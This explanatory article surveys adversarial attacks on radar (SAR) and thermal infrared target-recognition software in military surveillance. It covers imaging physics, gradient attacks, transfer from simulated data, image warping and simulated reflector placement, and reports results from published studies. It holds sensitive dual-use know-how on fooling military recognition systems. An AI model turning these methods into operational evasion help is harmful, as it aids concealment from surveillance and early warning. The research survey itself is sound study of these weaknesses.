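# Adversarial attacks on radar and infrared recognition in surveillance and early warning

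## How radar and thermal cameras form images, and how recognition software is fooled

Adversarial attacks on radar and infrared recognition are deliberate changes to a sensor image, or to the scene in front of the sensor, that cause recognition software to give a wrong answer. This software, called automatic target recognition (ATR), finds or identifies objects of interest in sensor data. Over the past decade, neural networks trained on labelled images have largely replaced older statistical methods. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image. It works at night and through cloud, so it can survey ground and sea when ordinary cameras can't. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that objects emit. They are used in surveillance to detect people and vehicles, and on satellites, where they are called overhead persistent infrared (OPIR),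 to monitor continuously for the heat of missile launches.

Recognition software is especially useful for radar images, because people find them hard to read. In *SAIPAS*, a simulation study of attacks on radar recognition, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) infer from this that the radar's owner probably relies on an algorithm and that an attacker has less need to hide a change from the human eye. The supply of images is also large. By their count, the company ICEYE alone was operating 48 SAR satellites in June 2025.

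### How a radar builds an image

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is a radar on a moving aircraft or satellite that points sideways at the ground. It sends out a pulse of microwaves, records the echo, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times a second. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. The radar can separate two objects if their distances from it differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth of the pulse. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, that difference is 30 cm. Very short pulses have enough bandwidth but need high peak power, so radars normally transmit longer, modulated pulses, as Doerry and Dickey explain in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* The usual choice is a chirp, a pulse whose frequency changes steadily from start to end.

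Position along the flight path is harder to measure because a radar beam spreads. Its width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. In *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues (2013) give an example with a wavelength of 3 cm and an antenna of 3 m. The beam is then 0.01 radians wide and covers 50 m at a distance of 5 km, so two trucks parked 40 m apart along the flight path would merge in the image. The problem is worse from orbit. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives a figure of about 4,250 m for the antenna a satellite would need to achieve 10 m resolution at a wavelength of about 5 cm.

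The solution is to use the platform's motion in place of a longer antenna. While the aircraft in the example flies 50 m, a point on the ground stays inside the beam, and the radar collects echoes from it at many successive positions. When the radar adds these echoes in phase, the result is like the output of an antenna 50 m long. Because the wave travels out and back, the resolution at any distance is half the length of the real antenna, or 1.5 m in this example.

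The recorded data show nothing recognisable until a computation called focusing adds the echoes together. The processor first compares each echo with a copy of the transmitted chirp, which squeezes the long pulse into a sharp spike at the right distance. It then makes the same kind of comparison along the flight path. As the radar passes a point, the distance r to that point shrinks and grows again in a predictable way, and the phase of the echo changes with it as −4πr/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Engineers can therefore calculate in advance the sequence of phases that a single point at each position would produce, and the processor adds up the echoes that fit. The result is a grid of pixels whose brightness measures how strongly each spot on the ground reflects the wave back to the radar.

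In a radar image, smooth surfaces such as roads and still water look dark because they reflect the wave away from the radar, as a tilted mirror would. Edges and corners send the wave back and look bright, so a vehicle often appears as a handful of bright spots on a dull background. A point that returns a strong echo is called a scattering centre, and radar engineers often describe a vehicle's image as a sum over such points. Many simulated attacks are based on this description, known as the attributed scattering centre model.

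Around the bright points the ground looks grainy. Each pixel covers a patch with many small reflectors, whose echoes arrive with different phases and partly reinforce or cancel each other. This grain is called speckle. Unlike ordinary noise, it would repeat if the radar imaged the scene again under identical conditions, according to NASA. The same cancellation makes the image of a vehicle change with viewing angle. According to *Reflectors for SAR Performance Testing* (Doerry, 2008), at a wavelength of 18 mm, two reflecting points go from full reinforcement to full cancellation when the difference in their distances from the radar changes by 4.5 mm. If the two points share a pixel and lie side by side a metre apart, a turn of about a quarter of a degree is enough. A recognition program therefore has to handle a target whose spots brighten and fade as the radar moves round it.

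A tall object blocks radar waves from reaching the ground behind it, leaving a black shadow in the image because no echo returns from there. The satellite operator Capella Space explains that the shadow lengthens as the sensor looks more sideways. In the lecture slides *SAR Phenomenology*, Doerry (2017) remarks that some objects are easier to identify by their shadow than by their echo, and that hiding a shadow is far harder than weakening an echo. Shadows also limit attackers, because nothing inside one reflects the radar. A computed attack that brightens shadow pixels may therefore be impossible to reproduce physically. Lemeire and colleagues find this fault in an earlier method.

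Some shapes return far more radar energy than their size suggests. A corner reflector consists of three flat plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A wave that enters it bounces from plate to plate and returns towards its source. This works over a fairly wide range of directions, though the echo weakens away from the central axis. Radar engineers routinely place corner reflectors in fields to test their instruments, because they can calculate the strength of the echo. The reflector appears in the image as a bright spot. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar*, very bright points can show up even when the object is much smaller than the resolution. Truck beds and window wells also form corners by accident. Researchers studying attacks favour purpose-made reflectors because they are cheap, need no power and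 produce a strong echo in one place.

Focusing is a linear operation, which simplifies those studies. Lemeire and colleagues can calculate the image of a reflector, add it to the stored image of a vehicle, and treat the sum as an image of both. This works as long as waves do not bounce between the reflector, the vehicle and the ground, but sometimes they do. One of Doerry's slides shows a tank that seems to have three gun barrels, two of them created by waves that bounced off the ground.

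### How a thermal camera builds an image

A thermal camera transmits nothing. It records the infrared radiation that every surface in the scene gives off and converts the strength of that radiation into grey levels, usually with warm things bright. (Near-infrared cameras are a different matter: they record reflected light, much as ordinary cameras do.)

How much a surface emits depends more on its temperature than on its emissivity, which measures how strongly it radiates at a given temperature on a scale from 0 to 1. The power emitted per unit of area is εσT⁴, where ε is emissivity, σ is a physical constant and T is absolute temperature. Because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, a surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) emits about 15 percent more than the same surface at 290 kelvin (17 °C). A surface at 300 kelvin with an emissivity of 0.83 emits as much as one at 290 kelvin with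 an emissivity of 0.95, so grey level alone does not distinguish them.

An opaque surface also reflects whatever fraction of radiation it does not absorb. The camera therefore receives ε times the radiation a perfect emitter would give off at the surface's temperature, plus (1 − ε) times the radiation that reaches the surface from its surroundings. Bare metal outdoors can look cold because much of what the camera receives from it is a reflection of cold sky. A real camera detects only a band of wavelengths, which changes the exact numbers but not the direction of either effect.

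Patterns printed to fool ordinary cameras do not carry over to thermal cameras because they depend on contrasts of colour. Inks of different colours on one sheet settle at nearly the same temperature and usually have similar emissivities, so the sheet appears as a more or less even grey in a thermal image. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) start from this point in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*. An attacker must change the heat that reaches the camera, by adding warm sources or covering warm surfaces, which allows much less freedom than printing. A covering made of a single material shows nearly the same grey value over its whole area, so the attacker can vary only its outline and its position on the object.

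### Naming a cropped object and finding one in a scene

Recognition software does two jobs with these images, classification and detection. A classifier labels a picture that already contains one centred object. A detector receives a whole scene and must find each object, draw a box round it and name it. Surveillance mostly needs detectors, but radar research mostly studies classifiers because of the data available.

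Most radar studies use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of images that the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. An airborne X-band radar, with a wavelength of about 3 cm, imaged ten types of vehicle from closely spaced directions all the way around. They included the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. The counts that Lemeire and colleagues list add up to 7,434 images at four angles of incidence, measured from the vertical. The images at 73 and 75 degrees include all ten types, but those at 45 and 60 degrees include only three.

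The public images are also centred and cropped, which suits a classifier but leaves a detector no wider scene to search. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, cites neural network accuracies above 99 percent on these images and notes that little public radar data shows vehicles in a wider landscape. All MSTAR images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions, so a network could in principle learn to recognise the patch of ground along with the vehicle. High accuracy on MSTAR is therefore weak evidence that a network would recognise a new vehicle of the same type on unfamiliar terrain, and the same doubt applies to attacks tested only on MSTAR.

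### The adversarial example

A neural network classifier is a long formula that turns pixel values into a score for each class. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula (the weights) to reduce a loss, a quantity that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The training program uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to work out how to change them. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the pixels of the image, which an attacker uses.

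An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model gets it wrong. For an image x with the correct label y, a model f and a loss L, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The bound ε keeps the change small. (Physicists use the same letter for emissivity, which is unrelated.) The size of δ can also be measured in other ways, such as by its Euclidean length. The choice of measure determines whether the attacker may change every pixel a little or a few pixels a lot.

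The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The attack changes every pixel by the full permitted amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. This works even when ε is tiny because the effects of the small changes add up. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and reports "tank" if the sum is above zero. The attack lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2, so the model no longer reports "tank" for an image that scored 0.15. If the same changes were made in random directions, most of their effects would cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.006, some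 thirty times less. A classifier's tolerance of random noise therefore doesn't show how well it tolerates deliberately chosen changes, and the gap widens with the number of pixels.

For a linear model one step already gives the best attack within the bound. Real networks bend, so the gradient at the original image misleads after a short distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore repeats a smaller step many times and recalculates the gradient at each new point:

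xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. PGD, the iterated version of FGSM, takes more computation but generally finds stronger attacks, so a model that withstands FGSM may still fail against PGD.

Another approach is to search for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's classification. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, did this for simulated SAR images of four simple shapes, such as cones and cylinders. Their basic network classified about 90 percent of the images correctly, and the smallest changes they found that altered its classification averaged about 2 percent of the image's magnitude. The shapes were far simpler than vehicles and the network was small, so the 2 percent figure is best taken as an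 illustration of how close an image can be to a decision boundary.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

The gradient in these formulas is computed from a particular model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model fully and computes its gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target's internals, and commonly builds a substitute model, creates an attack against it, and uses that attack on the target. Such an attack can transfer, meaning that it also succeeds against a model it was not built on, because networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar features.

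Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when the attacker knows less about the target. They used FGSM to attack a small network that sorted everyday colour photographs into ten classes with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker with complete knowledge cut that accuracy to 8 percent. One who knew neither the network's design nor its training data still cut it to 18 percent, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and partial knowledge gave results in between. Blurring the substitute's training images, to mimic an attacker with a different sensor, made the attack only 2 percentage points less effective. They caution that results vary from case to case. Colour photographs are also abundant, whereas an attacker building a substitute for a military radar classifier must first obtain suitable radar images.

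Attacks also differ in the access they require, independent of what the attacker knows. A digital attack changes the stored image, so the attacker needs access to the computers that hold the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with such access could do worse things than adjust pixels, so they concentrate on attacks from outside. A physical attack changes the scene that the sensor observes. The attacker can't control individual pixels, is limited to what objects and materials can do, and usually doesn't know where the sensor will look from. Radar also allows changes at a stage between the scene and the stored image, when the signal has been received but not yet focused into an image. Goodwin and colleagues calculated their training perturbations at this stage because they wanted changes closer to what a real echo might contain.

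Many radar papers describe attacks as "physical" when both the scene and the sensor are simulated. "Simulated physical" is more accurate. Lemeire and colleagues, who also use simulation, report that no one has yet demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system in the physical world.

An attacker who wants to hide a launcher needs the software to miss it (a false negative), while one who wants to waste the defender's time needs enough false alarms (false positives) to swamp the analysts who check each report or make them stop trusting the software. The software can also give a target the wrong label. A tank reported as a truck may drop off the analyst's list, but one reported as an armoured carrier will not. Most experiments with MSTAR classifiers count any wrong label as a success, so they do not measure concealment.

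### How experiments score an attack

Researchers commonly measure attacks on classifiers by the fooling rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. If a network labels 990 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 693 of those 990, the fooling rate is 70 percent, and accuracy falls from 99 percent to just under 30 percent. A fooling rate means little without knowing how large a change the attacker could make, whether the attack was white-box, and whether it changed the image or the scene.

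Detectors need a different score because they can fail in more ways. A detector produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence level, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object enough and has the right label. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all classes.

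Normal mean average precision (mAP) scores look low compared with classification accuracies, and they are not the percentage of objects found. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles digitally inserted into larger radar scenes, and it scored 57 percent without any attack. A drop in mAP can come from missed vehicles, wrong labels or boxes drawn around empty ground. The score does not show which, and the difference would matter a great deal to the operator of a warning system.

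## Experiments that alter the digital radar image

In *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based SAR image target recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called it an open question whether adversarial examples existed for radar classifiers. They ran three mainstream attack algorithms, white-box and black-box, against three classic networks for recognising targets in public radar images, and concluded that such networks are potentially vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based SAR ATR Algorithm* (2021) widened the test to seven kinds of perturbation and two public radar datasets.

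These experiments digitally alter finished images and do not involve the radar itself. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that early work found radar classifiers about as vulnerable to white-box attacks as classifiers of ordinary photographs. The wrong labels also seemed to depend on the object's structure and not to be random.

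In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks on MSTAR, with accuracies between 96 and just under 100 percent, and attacked each one using standard methods and full knowledge of the network. The single-step method FGSM had an average fooling rate of 69.75 percent, and its iterated version PGD reached 72.95 percent.

Papers calculate the fooling rate differently. Lemeire and colleagues count only images that the classifier got right before the attack. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), which restricts the attacker to physically plausible reflections, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of images. By that count, a classifier with 96 percent accuracy has a fooling rate of 4 percent before any attack. Differences of a few percentage points in fooling rate between papers therefore mean little.

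### One perturbation for every image

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the image before the classifier does. A universal perturbation avoids this. It is a single pattern δ that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any image, found by solving

maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where the sum runs over a large collection of images. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, tested such patterns in a strict black-box setting, in which the attacker has neither the victim network nor its training data. Besides MSTAR they used SARSIM, a set of simulated radar images of other vehicles, including cars and bulldozers. With a limit of 16 grey levels out of 255 per pixel, a single pattern fooled eight MSTAR classifiers 64.6 percent of the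 time on average.

They also measured what random noise with the same limit does to these networks, which many attack papers leave out.

| Network | Fooling rate, universal perturbation (%) | Fooling rate, uniform random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.4 | 24.5 |
| VGG11 | 53.0 | 6.4 |
| ResNet50 | 69.2 | 2.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.2 | 62.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.4 | 44.4 |
| AConvNet | 45.3 | 0 |
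| ShuffleNetV2 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 48.7 | 0.2 |

Random noise alone fooled the networks 26.7 percent of the time on average. ShuffleNetV2 had one of the highest fooling rates in the table, but noise fooled it nearly as often as the computed pattern did, so its high rate reflects general fragility more than the strength of the attack. The pattern fooled AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, less often, at 45.3 percent, but noise had no effect on it, so this result is better evidence of a real adversarial weakness.

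The results also differ sharply between vehicle types, which the average of 64.6 percent does not show. The pattern fooled each network on at least 81 of 100 images of the D7 bulldozer. On 100 images of the T-72 tank, it fooled seven of the eight networks 16 times or fewer, and five of those not at all, while the eighth, DenseNet121, got all 100 wrong. The reason is that the pattern pushes images towards a few labels. For all eight networks, these included the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, and for seven of them also the T-72. The networks therefore usually still label a T-72 correctly after the attacker adds the pattern, but they are likely to label a bulldozer as an armoured vehicle. An attacker could use this to create false alarms but not to hide tanks.

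In *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack on Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Image Recognition*, Zheng, Han and colleagues try to make an attack carry over to an unfamiliar network and produce a wrong label chosen in advance. This task is harder, and closer to what someone hiding a tank would need.

### Why speckle gets in the way of transfer

The 2022 experiments also tested how well the universal perturbation works when noise corrupts the attacked image. Additive noise lowered the average fooling rate only slightly, from 64.6 to 62.8 percent. Multiplicative noise, which randomly scales each pixel up or down much as speckle does, lowered it to 49.3 percent.

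Speckle also causes problems earlier, when the attacker computes the perturbation. The gradient for a radar image reflects how the substitute network responds to both the vehicle and the particular speckle pattern in that image. Another network will probably respond similarly to the vehicle, since it learned the same task, but there is no reason to expect it to respond similarly to the speckle. A perturbation that exploits the speckle is therefore overfitted to the substitute and works poorly on other networks.

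The speckle-variant attack, which Bowen Peng and others published in 2022, deals with this by changing the speckle at every step. If sₖ is the operation that alters the speckle at step k, the attacker uses the gradient of L(f(sₖ(xₖ)), y), whereas plain PGD uses the gradient of L(f(xₖ), y). The part of the gradient from the vehicle points roughly the same way each time and accumulates, while the part from the speckle changes direction and largely cancels. Over ten steps, a constant contribution grows tenfold, but a random one grows only by a factor of about √10, or 3.2.

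Low-frequency attacks achieve a similar result by concentrating the perturbation in the image's slow variations, which extend across many pixels and carry the overall shape and the layout of bright areas. Rapid variations from one pixel to the next include most of the speckle. Any network that recognises vehicles must use some of the slow variations, so perturbing them is more likely to disturb something that every network relies on.

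Results from attacks first developed for photographs support this reasoning. In a 2024 study, Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network as the substitute and attacked other networks trained on the same radar images. Plain PGD fooled them 51.87 percent of the time. A translation-invariant attack, which in effect blurs the gradient before each step and so favours slow variations, reached 78.67 percent. The universal perturbations of 2022 provide further support, since blurring the attacked images with a Gaussian filter lowered their average fooling rate only from 64.6 to 59.1 percent. With the weakest perturbation tested, however, the same blur lowered the rate from 36.8 to 22.6 percent, so fine detail does account for part of the effect.

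Other attacks target the network's internal features rather than its final answer. Early layers respond to simple things such as edges and bright spots, and they tend to be more alike across different network designs than later layers are. The attacker therefore alters the image so that the substitute's early or middle layers respond as differently as possible, hoping that the change will also fool the victim. In the 2024 comparison, a method of this kind fooled the victims 79.01 percent of the time. It also trained a separate network to produce the perturbations, so its lead over PGD can't be attributed to targeting features alone.

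Researchers disagree about whether to confine the perturbation to the vehicle. Several groups alter only the target's pixels, partly because an attacker might be able to change the vehicle's own echo but not that of the field around it. Kim, Han and colleagues warn that such an attack may overfit to the substitute model and fail against the model it is meant to fool. If they are right, more realistic digital attacks transfer less well, and the high fooling rates of whole-image attacks are a poor guide to what a restricted attacker could do.

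### An attacker who has only simulated images

In most transfer experiments, the substitute and the victim learn from the same measured images (images recorded by a real radar), which an actual attacker would struggle to get. Peng and colleagues argue that this makes the results misleading, because a military operator protects both its model and its data. But an attacker knows its own vehicles and can simulate radar images of them. The 2024 study by Peng and colleagues therefore tests how well an attack transfers when the attacker has only simulated images and the victim learned from measured ones.

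The researchers used SAMPLE, a public dataset from the Air Force Research Laboratory with 1,345 pairs of images. Each pair has one measured and one simulated image of the same type of vehicle from the same direction. The researchers trained eleven victim networks on the measured images and three substitute networks on the simulated ones. They then used the substitutes to compute a perturbation for each simulated image, added it to the measured partner, and checked whether the victims misclassified the result. The perturbation could again change each pixel by at most 16 grey levels out of 255.

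Attacks are much less effective when the attacker has simulated images instead of measured ones. With PGD and a ResNet-18 substitute, the average fooling rate fell from 51.87 percent with measured images to 24.97 percent with simulated images. Across six attack methods, the best result fell from 79.53 to 42.50 percent. Random noise fooled the victim models only 0.13 percent of the time, so even the weaker attacks did more than add noise.

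The researchers then looked for a better substitute without using any measured data. An attack computed on a simulated image works on its measured partner only if the gradients for the two images point in similar directions. The attacker can't check that, but can add random noise n to the simulated image x and compute

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + n)),

which is close to 1 when the noise hardly turns the gradient and close to 0 when the two directions are unrelated. They retrained the substitute to increase this number and then adjusted its structure to make its response smoother, while keeping its gradients similar to those of the retrained network. The table gives average fooling rates for PGD with each substitute.

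| Substitute network | Trained on measured images (%) | Trained on simulated images (%) | Simulated images, improved substitute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.87 | 24.97 | 47.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 49.57 | 17.63 | 46.10 |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35 | 39.02 | 52.72 |

The improvement closes most of the gap for PGD. Combined with the translation-invariant attack, the improved substitutes reached averages of 56 to 58 percent. However, the individual results vary widely. Before the improvement, attacks built on the ConvNeXt substitute fooled a ConvNeXt victim 81.56 percent of the time but a ResNet-18 victim only 14.57 percent of the time, so success depends heavily on whether the attacker guesses the victim's design.

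A substitute that recognised measured vehicles well was a poor basis for attack. Training the ResNet-18 on noisy simulated images raised its accuracy on measured images from 66.47 to 90.91 percent, but lowered its average fooling rate to 17.56 percent. The fully improved version recognised only 46.82 percent of measured images but had a fooling rate of 45.22 percent, averaged over five runs. Defenders therefore can't assume they are safe because simulated images train mediocre classifiers.

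Adding speckle to the simulated images or smoothing them with a median filter did not weaken the improved attack. The researchers suggest that the simulation mainly needs to reproduce the vehicle's electromagnetic structure accurately, which fits the argument that fine grain contributes little to transfer.

The design favours the attacker in some ways, since every simulated image has a measured partner from the same direction, and the substitute and victim models learn the same ten types of vehicle. The researchers argue that an attacker could work out the viewing geometry and the radar's settings from intelligence and received signals, but an estimate would match less exactly than the pairs in SAMPLE do. When they trained substitutes and victims on different random subsets, each with 70 percent of the data, the attacks transferred less well. They leave mismatches in viewing geometry, imaging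 settings and object types to future work.

The results are also hard to interpret because the dataset is so small that the researchers trained the victim networks on all the measured images, including the ones they then attacked. Networks are usually most confident about images they have already learned, so the attack might do better on new ones. But the victims' accuracy without an attack, 100 percent (99.78 for one of them), was measured on training data, so nobody knows how well they would recognise new images.

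### Warping the image

The attacks so far add something to the image. Zhang, Qin and colleagues bend it. Their method, space-reweighted adversarial warping (SRAW), treats the picture as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. It divides the sheet into nine cells, puts a control point at the centre of each, and moves the points slightly. A smooth interpolation formula, the thin-plate spline, carries the rest of the picture along. If ξ stands for the movements of the points and T for the warp, the attack solves

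maximise L(f(T(x, ξ)), y), subject to ‖ξ_centre‖ ≤ r₁ and ‖ξ_background‖ ≤ r₂,

with r₁ smaller than r₂. The central cell contains the vehicle and may move only a little, while the eight cells around it may move more. The attacker has just 18 numbers to choose, two for each point, compared with one for every pixel in an ordinary attack.

The method is based on the researchers' claim that an attack on a radar image usually has to be visible to work, which they call a basic dilemma between effect and stealth. They argue that small changes can hide in the colour and texture of a photograph, whereas a radar image of a vehicle has only a few bright spots and a lot of dull clutter. In their tests, loosening the limits on how far the points could move raised the fooling rate but also made the change easier to see. Attacks on photographs have the same trade-off, and the researchers did not run the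 same test on photographs to show that it is worse for radar images.

Their other idea, "negative robustness", is that a classifier may appear to resist attack because it relies largely on the background, so changes to the vehicle have little effect. As evidence, the researchers show heat maps that estimate which parts of an image influenced the classifier's answer. The highlighted areas lie more on the ground than on the target. SRAW is meant to exploit this by distorting the background most.

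SRAW had an average fooling rate of 78.62 percent over the eight networks, ranging from 70.59 percent on ConvNeXt to 85.94 percent on Swin-T. The best of the eight rival methods averaged 74.11 percent. Against a ResNet that had undergone adversarial training, SRAW reached 62.95 percent and the best rival 50.42 percent. That training used PGD, which adds to pixel values, so the ResNet had not been trained on warped images.

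SRAW scored best on two of three measures of visibility. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.57 for SRAW and between 0.44 and 0.56 for the other attacks, so even SRAW's changes are far from invisible. SRAW also had the lowest perceived difference, as measured from neural network features. It ranked only fifth of nine on pixel error, with a typical change of about 8 grey levels out of 255, against about 7 for PGD. SRAW thus changes pixel values slightly more than PGD but preserves the pattern better.

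The other methods may have been run below full strength, which would exaggerate the warp's lead. PGD should normally do at least as well as FGSM within the same limit, but in this comparison it did worse on three of the eight networks. The 2024 study, with a limit of 16 grey levels and a different dataset, reports a white-box fooling rate of 99.63 percent for PGD on a ResNet-18. The published averages are also white-box, so they don't show whether a warp transfers to a network the attacker has never seen.

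The evidence for negative robustness is suggestive but incomplete, because heat maps show only indirectly what a network uses, and SRAW moves the vehicle as well as the background. A cleaner test would distort only the background, or put the same vehicle on different ground, and measure how often the predicted label changes.

### What follows from attacks on stored images

All these experiments show that radar classifiers are fragile. Small, computed changes make accurate networks fail far more often than random noise of the same size usually does, and the weakness appears in many designs. According to *MAS-PD*, recent attack research has concentrated on convolutional networks, the older standard design. Vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, are also vulnerable. The two in the SRAW tests had fooling rates of 80.65 and 85.94 percent, both above the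 average.

A physical attacker can't set individual pixels, so these experiments don't show that anyone could produce the same changes through a real sensor. Zhang, Qin and colleagues say that producing their warp physically "remains challenging" and mention deceptive jamming, the transmission of false echoes, as a possible method for future work. Physical attacks may also succeed more often than the digital figures suggest. A real reflector can brighten a spot by far more than the 16 grey levels that these studies allow, so a network could resist every small perturbation and still fail when a bright object appears beside the target.

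Readers outside the field can easily confuse an attack on radar imaging with an attack on the software that reads the images. Chen (2022), in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, describes a 2021 experiment as an attempt to attack the "SAR imaging function". By the same account, however, the experimenters overlaid their changes on pictures that the radar had already returned, so they attacked only the software.

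Another weakness is the reliance on MSTAR, which *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) describes as a universal library for radar target recognition. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* used a version in which each of the ten types is represented by one vehicle. The class "T-72", for example, is a single tank, serial number 132. The networks train on 2,747 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and are tested on 2,425 images of the same ten vehicles taken from 15 degrees. This is another reason why high accuracy on MSTAR is weak evidence of accuracy on other vehicles of the same type.

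Zhang, Qin and colleagues made the test even easier by dividing the images at random, with three training images for every test image. Many test images therefore closely resemble a training image of the same vehicle on the same ground, seen from almost the same direction. A network can then do well on the test by memorising the background. Some of the negative robustness they report may therefore come from the dataset and how they divided it, in which case it would shrink in a network trained on many vehicles in many places.

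SAMPLE is not fully independent of MSTAR, because four of its ten vehicles, including the BMP-2 numbered 9563 and the BTR-70 numbered C71, have the same serial numbers as vehicles in MSTAR. Its images also cover only 70 degrees around each vehicle. The 2024 study therefore adds a more realistic attacker, but its set of targets is not really new.

None of the experiments described here attacks a radar foundation model, a large network trained on varied radar data and then adapted to particular tasks. Its training data would cover many more kinds of ground, so it should rely less on one familiar field. It might not be harder to fool, though, because the transfer results suggest that attacks work partly through features that any accurate recogniser needs.

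## Simulations of reflecting objects placed in a radar scene

An attacker who can't access the stored image can still put objects on the ground. Each object's echo fills several pixels in a pattern that depends on the object, the radar and the viewing direction. Researchers studying this kind of attack therefore search over descriptions of objects, then calculate the resulting pixels.

### A vehicle as a sum of scattering centres

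The attributed scattering centre model, which describes a vehicle's echo as a sum over its scattering centres, holds when the wavelength is much shorter than the parts of the vehicle. At frequency f, and from direction φ along the stretch of flight that forms the image, centre i contributes

Eᵢ(f, φ) = Aᵢ · (jf/f_c)^αᵢ · exp(−j4πf(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)/c) · sinc(2πfLᵢ sin(φ − φ̄ᵢ)/c) · exp(−2πfγᵢ sin φ).

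Here f_c is the radar's centre frequency, c is the speed of light and j is the imaginary unit. Seven numbers describe the centre. A is its strength, and x and y are its position. The first exponential turns this position into a phase by the same −4πr/λ rule used in focusing. The exponent α sets how the echo changes with frequency and depends on shape: 1 for a corner reflector, 0 for a sphere, −1 for diffraction at a sharp corner. L and φ̄ are the centre's length and orientation. The sinc factor (sin u divided by u) models how a long straight edge returns a strong flash when the radar faces it squarely and much less from other directions. A point-like object has zero length, so its sinc factor equals 1, and γ describes how its echo slowly fades with angle.

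To simulate an added object, researchers choose the seven numbers, calculate the echo over a grid of frequencies and directions, and apply an inverse Fourier transform. This produces an image of the object alone, including the faint streaks (sidelobes) that surround any bright point in a radar image.

### A search for a few added scatterers

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* introduced the Scattering Model-Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA) in 2022. If Θ is the list of parameters for one, two or three added scatterers, and I(Θ) is their calculated image, the attack solves

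maximise L(f(x + I(Θ)), y), subject to Θ_min ≤ Θ ≤ Θ_max.

Three scatterers have 21 parameters, whereas a digital attack on AConvNet, the small radar network, can alter 7,744 pixels. The researchers also cap each scatterer's strength at that of the vehicle's strongest echo.

The formula for the image is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter. Following the gradient alone often fails because a scatterer that starts in an unhelpful place gets stuck there. The algorithm therefore starts from 100 random arrangements for each image and adjusts them in steps of random length. It keeps every step that raises the loss, and about half of the others to escape dead ends. The search ends when the network's confidence in the correct label drops below 10 percent, or after 90 rounds.

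The researchers tested SMGAA on 1,000 MSTAR images, 100 for each type of vehicle. All eight networks had classified these images correctly without the attack, so every error was due to the attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, one scatterer fooled the networks 53.7 percent of the time on average, two scatterers 77.1 percent and three 87.2 percent. The rate for one scatterer ranged from 39.5 percent on MobileNetV2 to 67.3 percent on AlexNet.

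The attack transfers poorly between networks. Three scatterers computed on one network fooled the others only 25.7 percent of the time on average. The best substitute, VGG11, reached 33.0 percent. The speckle-variant attack, allowed the same total change, averaged 38.3 percent, so limiting the attacker to plausible echoes seems to reduce transfer somewhat.

SMGAA also scored far above PGD, which reached 53.8 percent in the comparison with three scatterers, but PGD was at a disadvantage. The researchers spread the scatterers' total change over the whole image, which left PGD about 1.4 grey levels per pixel, while most digital studies allow 16. The results after a Gaussian blur are more useful. SMGAA's rate fell from 87.2 to 70.4 percent and PGD's from 53.8 to 12.1 percent. A bright spot several pixels wide survives smoothing that wipes out a faint pattern, and a real reflector would have the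 same advantage.

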